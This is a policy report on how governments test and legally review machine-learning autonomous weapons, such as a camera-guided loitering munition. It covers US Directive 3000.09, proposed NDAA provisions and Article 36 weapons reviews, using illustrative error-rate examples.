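# Predictability and reliability criteria for machine-learning weapons in government reviews

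## What do governments review before they field an autonomous weapon, and what changes when part of it is learned?

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, then dives on it and explodes. Suppose an army wants to buy one for use against armored vehicles. The crew draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and launches. A trained image recognizer processes video from a camera in the nose, and when it registers an armored vehicle, the munition attacks with no further action by the crew. The crew has chosen the type of target, the area and the time limit, but not the specific vehicle.

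This makes the munition an autonomous weapon system, meaning that once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who or what selects the target. A weapon that engages only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, is not. "Armored vehicles inside this box" is a class, so the munition is autonomous.

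Weapons close to the example already exist. The nearest one described in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without operator control. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can recognize and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. An army could remove the requirement for an operator's decision without modifying the aircraft, and the weapon would then fall into a different category.

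### Policy approval, legal review and testing

Three kinds of official scrutiny stand between such a munition and the troops who would use it.

In policy approval, senior officials decide whether the government wants the weapon and on what terms. Directive 3000.09 requires this review twice for most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research and engineering official. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but a recent statute requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

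Government lawyers usually conduct a legal weapons review, which examines whether the weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review each new weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. For an autonomous weapon, that policy calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

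Technical testing and certification produce the measurements. Engineers verify that the system meets its specification and validate that it does what its users need. They look for faults during design in developmental testing, then have typical users try the weapon under realistic conditions in operational testing. In the United States, the military departments run these tests. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards for developmental testing and safety certification, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for operational testing and for testing later changes.

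Just Security reports that a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so parts of the January 2023 wording may be out of date soon, if they aren't already.

A lawyer has to judge whether the munition can distinguish a troop carrier from a bus. An under secretary has to judge the risk of an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Neither flies the munition, so both depend heavily on what the testers measured. A gap in the test evidence therefore leaves a gap in the legal and policy judgments, and most of the problems that a learned component causes are in the test evidence.

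### How a recognizer is made

Engineers train the munition's recognizer on a large collection of pictures. Some show armored vehicles from the air, at different angles and distances, and others show trucks, buses, tractors, sheds and empty road. People label each picture with what it contains. The recognizer is a neural network, a mathematical function with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers run the pictures through it in batches. After each batch, a training program compares the network's output with the labels and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the outputs mostly agree with the labels, and the engineers test the network on labeled pictures that they kept out of training.

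No one writes down what an armored vehicle looks like. The network learns this from labeled pictures, along with any accidental patterns they contain. If most of the tanks in the collection stood on bare earth and most of the trucks on asphalt, the network may have learned something about road surfaces. The weapon also needs data in flight, because a trained algorithm must process data before it can produce a decision, as Kostopoulos (2019) explains in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision Making*.

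The trained network gives each object in view a score, say between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that the object is an armored vehicle only if engineers have adjusted the scores to match observed outcomes, and only for pictures like those they used to make the adjustment. The designers then choose a threshold, *t*, and the weapon treats any object that scores at least *t* as a target.

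An armored vehicle that scores below *t* is counted as a miss, and any other object that scores *t* or more is counted as a false target. Raising *t* increases misses and reduces false targets. In this invented example, testers show the recognizer 1,000 armored vehicles and 10,000 other objects and count both kinds of error at three values of *t*. The last column applies the same error rates to a search area with 10 armored vehicles and 500 other objects.

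| Threshold | Armored vehicles missed, of 1,000 | Other objects treated as targets, of 10,000 | Wrong objects as a share of everything treated as a target in the search area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 300 | 61% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 50 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 5 | 4% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the recognizer misses 5 percent of armored vehicles and mistakes 3 percent of other objects for them. In the search area, which contains 10 armored vehicles and 500 other objects, it would on average treat 9.5 of the vehicles and 15 of the other objects as targets, so most of its targets would not be armored vehicles. Raising the threshold to 0.95 nearly eliminates the false targets, but the recognizer then misses four in ten armored vehicles.

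The share of wrong objects depends on the surroundings as much as on the threshold. Over a desert with 10 armored vehicles and only 20 other objects, the threshold of 0.80 would bring that share down from 23 percent to about 1 percent, with the recognizer unchanged. A reviewer therefore needs to know the traffic in the area as well as the error rate. The reviewer also needs to know whether the rate is per frame or per object, because a munition that films the same bus in two hundred frames has two hundred chances to misidentify it, unless the designers require agreement across several frames.

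Moving the threshold cannot reduce both missed targets and mistaken strikes at once. Reducing both requires a better recognizer, whose scores for armored vehicles and for everything else overlap less. A reviewer also cannot demand a threshold so high that the weapon never fires, because Directive 3000.09 defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. Somebody has to decide how many missed tanks to accept to avoid mistakenly striking one bus, because training the network does not determine that number.

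### Rules that can be read, and parameters that cannot

Autonomous weapons existed before machine learning was used in them. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar emitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A simplified weapon of this type might follow a hand-written rule to attack if a signal's frequency lies within a certain band and its pulses match an entry in a stored list of enemy radars. A reviewer can read the rule, trace it to a line in the specification, work out which signals would trigger an attack, and order tests just inside and just outside the band. If something goes wrong, an engineer can usually find the faulty line of code.

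The camera-guided munition has no such line. Anyone with the file can print its parameters, but a reader cannot tell from millions of decimal numbers why a grain trailer scored 0.97. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that small changes to the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee the behavior. It contrasts this with deterministic software, but a network with fixed parameters is normally deterministic too, so the same frame gives the same score. Nobody tests every possible input to a large conventional program either.

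The hand-written rule lets an engineer reason about the cases between the tests. If the radar-seeking weapon responds correctly at the two ends of its frequency band, the engineer can show from the code that it will respond correctly in the middle. If a learned classifier scores two photographs of a tank at 0.95, the engineer has no comparable way to show how it will score a third, taken from a slightly different angle with a branch across the turret.

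Official categories mostly ignore this difference. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive defines weapons by the operator's role and not by the sophistication of the technology. The radar-seeking weapon and the camera-guided one therefore fall in the same class, although the directive adds some duties for systems with AI capabilities. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) objects that existing treaties, principles and deployment norms do not separate conventional autonomous weapons from those built on modern AI, and argues that the latter need their own rules. The objection is sound with regard to evidence, since a reviewer cannot examine the two weapons in the same way, but it is weaker for the weapon as a whole, because most of the munition can still be conventional. The code that keeps it inside the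 box, ends the search when time runs out and arms the warhead can be written as ordinary rules and checked by ordinary methods. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, similarly urges governments to treat these weapons as "systems of systems" and not to look at the AI components alone.

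How long test results stay relevant also depends on when the model stops learning. If engineers freeze its parameters before fielding, the weapon flies with the same recognizer that the testers examined, although its surroundings may change.

To retrain a model between missions, the army collects and labels footage from the last month's flights, trains the model again and loads the new parameters. The weapon's airframe, code and name stay the same, but the function that turns pictures into scores is new, and it may do worse on some objects that the old version handled well. Directive 3000.09 calls for tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data," which plainly implies that such updates will occur. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring new testing when machine learning changes the system's operating state.

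A model that learns in use adjusts its parameters during the mission. The version that selects a target may be only a few minutes old, and no tester will have seen it. Reviewers could examine the learning procedure and any limits on it, but not the version that will select the target. Spazian and colleagues record that governments negotiating on autonomous weapons at the United Nations have listed a capacity for "self-learning and evolution" among the characteristics they need to understand.

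### Reliability, predictability and robustness

Reviewers ask for weapons that are reliable, predictable and robust, and official texts often run the words together. They describe separate properties.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. If 96 of 100 test launches over open ground in clear weather hit an armored vehicle, testers would estimate the munition's reliability in those conditions at 96 percent. Robustness is the degree to which performance holds when inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or through an enemy's action. The same munition might hit only 55 times in 100 once defenders cover their vehicles with nets and branches, so it would be reliable in the stated conditions but not robust. A weapon that hit its target 70 times in 100 in sun, rain and snow, with or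 without nets, would be robust but not very reliable.

Predictability is the degree to which people can say beforehand what a system will do, and with what effects, in the conditions of use. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, stress that it covers both correct and incorrect outcomes, and that it depends on whether people can foresee the outcome at the time of deployment. Explaining a strike afterwards, however convincingly, does not make it predictable. A munition that misses every vehicle under a net is unreliable against netted vehicles but quite predictable if the crew knows about the defect. The munition with 96 hits in 100 may be less predictable if its four failures were a bus, a shed, a grain trailer and a friendly ambulance, and no one can find anything they have in common.

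*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. The idea has some appeal for the munition. Suppose one recognizer mistakes 1 percent of other objects for armored vehicles, all of them tracked farm machines, while another mistakes half a percent, scattered across every kind of object. The second has the lower error rate, but a commander can avoid the first one's errors by keeping it away from farmland and has no equivalent precaution for the second. This advantage holds only if the pattern of errors stays the same in the field and the battle is not on farmland.

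In the UNIDIR report *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel distinguished two senses of predictability that reviewers can easily confuse. A system is technically predictable if it performs its task as well in use as it did in testing, in earlier uses or on its training data. Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate the system's individual actions and their effects in a real mission.

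A technically sound munition can still do poorly on the operational measure. Even if its recognizer performs over the battlefield exactly as it did on the range, the crew does not know which vehicle it will strike, when, or who will be standing nearby, because they have handed over the choice of target. The radar-seeking weapon has the same problem, because the crew can understand its rule without knowing where the enemy has parked the radar. Conversely, a recognizer of doubtful consistency might be operationally tolerable for ten minutes over a stretch of open sea that holds only enemy landing craft.

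A learned component mainly puts technical predictability at risk. In its summary of Holland Michel's later report *Known Unknowns*, UNIDIR (2021) warns that autonomous systems will not always perform in the field as they did in testing, because the data they encounter can differ from the data used to develop them, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Holland Michel, quoted by UNIDIR, calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable." It is fair to call a single failure unforeseeable, but testers may still be able to estimate how often an object recognizer errs in conditions they have sampled, even if they cannot predict which object it will get wrong next.

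Spazian and colleagues conclude that predictability is not fixed and can't be measured universally, because it varies with the environment and with how well users understand the system. They also judged in 2021 that weapons performing every step of a mission autonomously were probably not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. The reports about the V2U cast doubt on the judgment about feasibility, and one army evidently considers such weapons desirable. Their more cautious finding has held up better: limited autonomy, in specific tasks and under specific conditions, could be feasible and lawful if states apply the law throughout the weapon's life. For the munition, those conditions include the box on the map and the time limit. If a crew enlarges the box from two square kilometers to two hundred and extends the search from ten minutes to two hours, the recognizer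 stays the same, but the crew can say far less about what the munition will hit.

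## What must a weapon show under the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires limits on the size of the munition's box and the length of its search, but sets no maximum for either. The munition must keep to these limits, and testing must give officials "sufficient confidence" in this and several other things. Paragraph 1.2.a states the general policy, section 3 covers testing, and section 4 lists what senior officials must verify before they approve a weapon.

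A requirement is measurable as written if two test teams with the same records would have to agree on whether the munition had met it. Only a few of the directive's requirements are measurable in this sense. For the rest, someone must first supply a number or define a term.

### The general policy

Under paragraph 1.2.a, the munition must "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. This comes close to requiring predictability, since testers can check it only against a prediction written beforehand. A trial could disprove a program office's prediction that the munition will find 85 of 100 vehicles in the open and 60 of 100 under nets, but not a prediction that it will "perform effectively." Paragraph 1.2.a does not require the prediction to be numerical, or even demanding.

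The directive covers only enemy countermeasures that are "realistic and practicable," a phrase the department added in 2023. Testers don't have to prepare for every trick an enemy could imagine, but someone has to judge which tricks are practicable. Adaptation is harder to test than any single trick. If a range crew hangs the same nets on the same vehicles every week, the test measures robustness to nets, not to an enemy who notices which vehicles survived and disguises the others in the same way.

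The limits on time and place are the easiest part of the policy to measure. The weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Testers can log the munition's position and the time of each attack, then check for strikes outside that area or after the deadline.

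The 2012 version of the directive, drafted by a working group that Paul Scharre led, required only a limit on time. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the revision, Scharre (2023) concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. His reading is right, although an area of two hundred square kilometers would still count as a limit. The paragraph also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints," which are harder to check. A munition meant only for clear weather needs some way to detect fog, and its recognizer may keep giving high scores in fog.

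The weapon must also be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures." Testers can measure how far performance falls when conditions change, but whether the weapon is sufficiently robust is a judgment. The directive's glossary defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, and the causes it lists include human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield." A mistaken strike therefore counts as a failure even if the enemy used a decoy or nobody foresaw the situation.

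The definition of an unintended engagement depends on what commanders or operators intended. The munition's commander intended to engage a class of target, armored vehicles inside the box. Before testers can score a trial, they also need written answers on whether that class includes an armored ambulance, a burned-out hulk, or a friendly troop carrier that took a wrong turn.

Collateral damage counts as an unintended engagement when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The same blast beside a farmhouse may therefore be an unintended engagement in one operation and an accepted loss in another. Testers can measure the blast, but they can't determine from the test how much damage is allowed.

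Paragraph 1.2.a also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre links this new requirement to the rise of deep neural networks. An auditor can check where the munition's training pictures came from and who labeled them, but the directive sets no standard for what counts as an explanation of a network's score.

### The testing requirements

Section 3 of the directive applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the military buys it. Each must go through "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" developmental and operational testing, but the directive doesn't define either adjective. A reviewer can confirm that the tests took place and compare the test range with the intended battlefield, but the section doesn't set a minimum number of trials or list the conditions to cover.

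The directive requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior." In the 2012 version, this meant behavior caused by the effects of a complex operational environment on the system. The 2023 version drops that qualification, so the phrase can now also cover unexpected behavior that arises from interactions among a system's own parts. For example, if two munitions search the same area and the first destroys a vehicle, the smoke could change how the second one's recognizer scores everything nearby. Engineers who tested each munition alone would not have seen this effect.

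Reviewers can measure how hard the testers looked for such behavior, for instance by the number and variety of simulated missions, but not how much of it remains. If the testers find none, there may be none to find, or they may have looked in the wrong places.

If the weapon includes AI, the tests must also verify and validate that the AI is "robust according to design requirements." This can be measured when the design requirements contain numbers, and the directive lets each program set those requirements. Other clauses cover rapid reprogramming and testing after later changes.

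### What officials verify at each stage

Section 4 governs the senior review. Three kinds of weapons are exempt from that review: semi-autonomous weapons; operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets (equipment, not people); and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. Exempt weapons must still meet paragraph 1.2.a and section 3. The munition fits none of these exemptions, so it needs approval at both stages unless it receives a waiver.

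| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding | Measurable as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the system, doctrine and training allow it | No; "appropriate" has no scale |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within intended limits, or the weapon stops or asks the operator | No separate item | Yes, once someone states the limits |
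| Risks to non-targets | The design and the planned manner of use account for them | No separate item | No; "account for" sets no level of risk |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety and security features are in place to minimize them, along with a monitoring regime | The presence of features, yes; "minimize," no |
| Testing and reliability | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability "to a sufficient standard" | Tests assess these qualities and demonstrate rapid reprogramming | The existence of plans and tests, yes; sufficiency and rapidity, no |
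| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and controls are easy to understand | Partly, through trials with typical users |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Use of the AI will be consistent with them | No |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete | Completion, yes |

The item on non-targets is the closest section 4 comes to covering a recognizer's false-target rate. It was added in 2023, and Scharre considers it important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. Yet it appears only on the list for formal development, when the final version of the recognizer may not exist. The list for fielding has no separate item on non-targets, although by then testers could report how often the trained network mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

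Officials can still ask for the false-target rate. Paragraph 1.2.a applies throughout, and the fielding list requires testing that is "consistent with the potential consequences of unintended engagement." But no item requires the program office to report the rate to them.

The two entries on testing also set different requirements for reliability. Before development, there must be plans to establish it "to a sufficient standard," but before fielding, the tests need only "assess" it. On a literal reading, a munition would meet the second requirement even if a competent trial put its reliability at 40 percent. The officials would presumably refuse to approve such a weapon, but they would be using their own judgment, because it would not have failed a stated criterion.

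The monitoring regime comes closest to addressing distribution shift, because it must "identify and address changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. A reviewer can check whether anyone collects footage from the munition's flights and compares it with the training images. The directive does not specify how large a difference should lead the army to ground the weapon.

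### No failure rate

The directive does not state how often a weapon may strike the wrong target. It scales the standard to the consequences of an unintended engagement, so a munition for use over a village needs stronger evidence than one for use over open water, but it does not specify how much evidence either requires. Its definition of minimizing failure also refers to "acceptable levels" without specifying them. Scharre interprets the phrase to mean that the department does not expect zero failures.

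Suppose the program office specified that the munition may mistake no more than 1 in 2,000 non-target objects for a target. At that rate, in the search area described earlier, which has 500 such objects, it would pick out an average of one wrong object in every four full searches. At a rate of 1 in 50, it would average ten per search. The directive's wording allows either figure if officials find it acceptable and the munition still meets its mission objectives, though officials seem very unlikely to approve the second.

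A single acceptable error rate might not suit every weapon the directive covers. These include ship-defense systems and loitering munitions, and a rate that is tolerable at sea may be intolerable in a town. Separate rates for different uses would address this problem, but the department did not include them.

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre notes that this is new and expects it to help determine how safe and reliable a weapon must be to win approval. The clause appears in a sentence about science and technology priorities, alongside the development of new test methods, which suggests that in 2023 the department still regarded the thresholds as a research problem. It includes no deadline and no requirement to publish.

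The directive contains no threshold, and Scharre cites none. The department may have set thresholds since then, in guidance or for particular weapons, but outsiders would have trouble finding out. The department has largely not been forthcoming about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

The under secretary's duties also differ for the learned and conventional parts of a weapon. For all non-AI elements, such as the munition's timer and geographic limit, the under secretary must oversee "concrete, testable requirements." For AI, such as the munition's recognizer, the under secretary works with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer on testable requirements for carrying out the department's AI ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy. The recognizer's requirements therefore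 come from general principles.

One of those principles, "Reliable," calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses over the system's whole life. It does not mention a probability of failure, so the recognizer could satisfy it without anyone having established its reliability in the engineering sense. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer also issues guidance on testing AI capabilities in weapons, and any numbers for learned components could appear there.

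### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In 2012, the US Department of Defense wrote that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. In 2023, it changed "will ensure" to "will provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls "a softer requirement."

Other passages changed in the same direction. The officials who approve a weapon once had to "ensure" the items on the two lists, and now they "verify" them. The 2012 version required a regression test of the software after changes, while the 2023 version calls for testing by the "best-available" means. Scharre welcomes this as flexibility for a fast-moving technology.

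The revision softened only some of the directive's language. Section 3, on testing, still opens with "to ensure," a stronger verb than the one now in the policy it serves. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation used to judge whether a weapon had undergone "sufficient" testing, and now judges whether it has met standards for "rigorous" testing. The revision also added the limit on area, the item on non-targets and the monitoring regime.

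Scharre is right about the verb, but testing could never provide the guarantee in the old wording. No finite set of trials can ensure how the munition's recognizer will score a scene it has never been shown. Testing can produce statistical confidence, which takes two numbers to state. Testers might report, for example, that they are 95 percent confident that the munition treats fewer than 1 in 100 other objects as targets. The directive specifies neither number, but its new standard, unlike the old guarantee, becomes usable once officials set both.

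How officials apply the directive depends partly on who holds office. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo is a general AI strategy, not a test standard for weapons, but officials who share its priorities could accept weaker evidence than their predecessors would have, without changing the directive.

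### Which text is in force

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The reviews are meant to keep up with rapid changes in what AI systems can do. Basumallik and colleagues add that the memorandum also refers to adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the short deadline in a letter a week after the signing.

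The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the January 2023 text remains the governing public version. The department may have revised the directive without publishing the new text. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires it to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons, but the public may never see such a briefing.

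The department is organizing to field more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo that gives a new four-star headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems until October 1, 2027, to reach initial operational capability. Her report does not mention a new version of the directive.

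### What Congress may write into law

Congress is considering rules on autonomous weapons in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense policy bill, and the two chambers have taken different approaches. Unlike the directive, these rules would be statute, which the Pentagon cannot rewrite.

According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House committee's text would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and terminates each use of force. They describe no test criteria in the text and no duty to record targeting logic.

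The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a more detailed text. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would codify the existing review process and add criteria for verification, validation and testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office faces a steep proposed budget cut, would have to ensure that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries and are robust enough to minimize failures. This would restore the word "ensure" from the 2012 directive and make one official responsible for meeting that requirement.

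Under the same text, weapons would have to keep records of "target selection data and logic." For a weapon with hand-written rules, that could mean the rule and the signal that triggered it. The camera-guided munition has no such rule, so the closest equivalent would be the video frames, the scores, the threshold and the version of the network. Investigators could use these to rerun the decision, but they might still be unable to explain it. The munition also destroys itself when it attacks, so it would have to transmit the record first, possibly through enemy jamming.

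The committee would also create a central repository of data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could help reveal errors too rare to show up in trials. If one unit's munition locks onto a bus and breaks off only because it reaches its time limit, other units would benefit from knowing, but someone has to notice the near miss and report it. To calculate a failure rate, analysts would also need to know how many times units had used the weapon and over what terrain.

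Most of the committee's language follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. The committee's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), uses the same section heading for its rules on acquiring autonomous weapons. The Coons-Reed bill does not include the repository or the duty to record targeting logic. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee also borrowed substantial portions of a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, which may be the source of both provisions.

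Coons and Reed copy much of sections 3 and 4 of the directive almost word for word, so most of the unmeasured terms would become law too. The main changes are that the under secretary for research and engineering would verify a weapon, alone before development and in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding, and that each verification would last three years.

The bill would also divide weapons into two levels, by whether a failure poses "little to no" or "moderate to high" risk to human life or safety. It sets no failure rate for either level. A working group would develop safety standards, but the bill gives no figures for those either.

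One of the bill's exceptions comes closer to a measurable standard. After a review, the secretary of defense could exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The congressional defense committees would have 30 days to object. Testers could try to make that comparison by running both systems through the same trials, but someone would still have to choose the trials and decide how to weigh a missed tank against a damaged bus.

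None of this is law yet, and the final act could keep, rewrite or drop any of the provisions on autonomous weapons. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October, the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A month later, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) was still urging Congress to finish the bill, and in early December lawmakers were still debating its controls on chip exports.

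## What do legal weapons reviews and other governments' rules require?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances," break international law. Unlike Directive 3000.09, this is a treaty duty that no defense ministry can rewrite. It binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including Britain, Germany, Australia, Ukraine, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined. Some of them review their weapons anyway, and lawyers disagree over whether customary law, which applies to every state, requires them to.

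The article doesn't specify a review procedure. A state can assign the review to one lawyer or a committee, rely on the manufacturer's tests or run its own, and keep the result secret. Membership of the protocol is therefore a poor indicator of how a state reviews weapons in practice. Ukraine's delegate observes in the machine-made transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some states have effective reviews without having joined the protocol, while some members have none.

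The words "some or all" allow the reviewer to approve a weapon with restrictions if only some of its uses would be unlawful. If every use would be unlawful, the state may not use the weapon. The camera-guided munition might be lawful against a tank column on an empty plain but unlawful beside a market town, so the reviewer has to determine where the boundary between lawful and unlawful circumstances lies.

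### The rules a reviewer applies

Two of the rules concern the weapon itself. The first forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering to combatants. Whether the munition does so depends on its warhead and hardly at all on the recognizer. The second forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, either because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or because nobody can limit their effects as the law requires. Lawyers often give the German V-2 rocket as an example, since its crews could aim it at a city but not at a factory.

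A bad enough recognizer could make the munition indiscriminate too. In the earlier example, the share of objects the munition treats as targets that are not armored vehicles ranges from 4 percent at the highest threshold to 61 percent at the lowest. The law sets no percentage at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about a figure between those two.

The other rules govern attacks. Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

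Reviewers have traditionally left most of this to the commander. A lawyer reviewing a rifle does not ask whether it can tell a soldier from a farmer, because the soldier holding it will do that. But the munition's crew never sees the vehicle that the munition will strike, so either the recognizer must pick out the right objects or the crew must prevent mistakes in advance by choosing where and when to use the munition. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders therefore argue in *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) that reviewers should look beyond the traditional rules on weapons and examine how a weapon performs any function that the law of attack regulates.

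Their argument is persuasive for distinction, which a tester can partly reduce to questions about objects, such as how often the munition attacks ambulances. It is harder to apply to proportionality, because the value of destroying a tank depends on the battle that day, which the recognizer receives no information about. A reviewer can only ask whether commanders will have enough information to judge proportionality before launch.

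### Why the review depends on a forecast

A reviewer judges a weapon by its normal or expected use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organization that promotes the law of war, took this view in its 1987 commentary on the protocol. Soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully, and under this standard reviewers don't have to consider every possible misuse, but they do have to predict how the weapon will be used.

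The program office has to describe the munition's expected use, including the terrain, weather, target vehicles and amount of civilian traffic. The reviewer then needs to know what the munition will do in those conditions, and what will happen to the people and objects nearby, before comparing the result with the rules. If nobody can say how the munition will behave over a road full of buses, the reviewer has no expected effects to assess and can't answer the legal question. A review therefore needs predictability, even though Article 36 does not contain the word.

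For an artillery shell, the reviewer can get the forecast from firing tables, which list how widely shells scatter at each range, and can use physics to estimate the scatter at ranges that testers did not measure. For the radar-seeking weapon, an engineer can reason from the written rule. For a learned recognizer, the reviewer has little besides the test record. If the testers filmed only in summer, the lawyer cannot use a legal argument to extend their results to snow.

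Any forecast given to a commander also depends on the test figures. Suppose each munition attacks one object, chosen at random from everything in the search area that scores above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, about 23 attacks in 100 would hit something other than an armored vehicle, and with the threshold at 0.95, about 4 would. If a fifth of those objects were occupied civilian vehicles, the commander should expect four or five such strikes per hundred attacks at the lower threshold and fewer than one at the higher. Lawyers might assess these strikes under distinction or precautions rather than proportionality, but they would need the same figure in each case. If the testers' error rate is off by a factor of ten, the forecast will be too, and careful legal reasoning won't correct it.

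### Stages, conditions and second reviews

The ICRC's *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006) predates modern image recognizers, but much of its advice applies to them. It recommends that reviewers examine a weapon together with how troops will use it, and it lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism among the facts they need. It also recommends starting reviews early and repeating them if a modification alters the weapon's function or effects.

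Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute applied the same approach to newer technology in *Article 36 Reviews* (2017). They also urged states to start reviews early, give military lawyers technical training, and teach engineers some law. An early review could change the munition's design. A lawyer who sees the plans before the model is trained can ask whether the training pictures include armored ambulances while engineers can still add some. If the question first comes up a month before fielding, the lawyer can get little more than a restriction on use.

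Restrictions can still help a lot by bringing the permitted use closer to what the testers measured. For example, a reviewer might approve the munition only for daylight, only with the threshold locked at 0.95, and only in areas smaller than four square kilometers with no settlement inside. These conditions are useful because the crew can check all of them before launch. A condition such as "do not use where the scene differs from the training data" would address the danger more directly, but a crew looking at a map cannot apply it.

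A reviewer also has to say which version of the network the approval covers, because new parameters may bring new errors.

### What Britain, Australia and others have written down

Britain's main text on military AI is a Ministry of Defence rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It covers every use of AI in the ministry, from office software to weapons. Ministry staff must follow its directions much as they would an order, but it is not a statute, and the ministry can rewrite it. Military lawyers conduct the Article 36 review separately.

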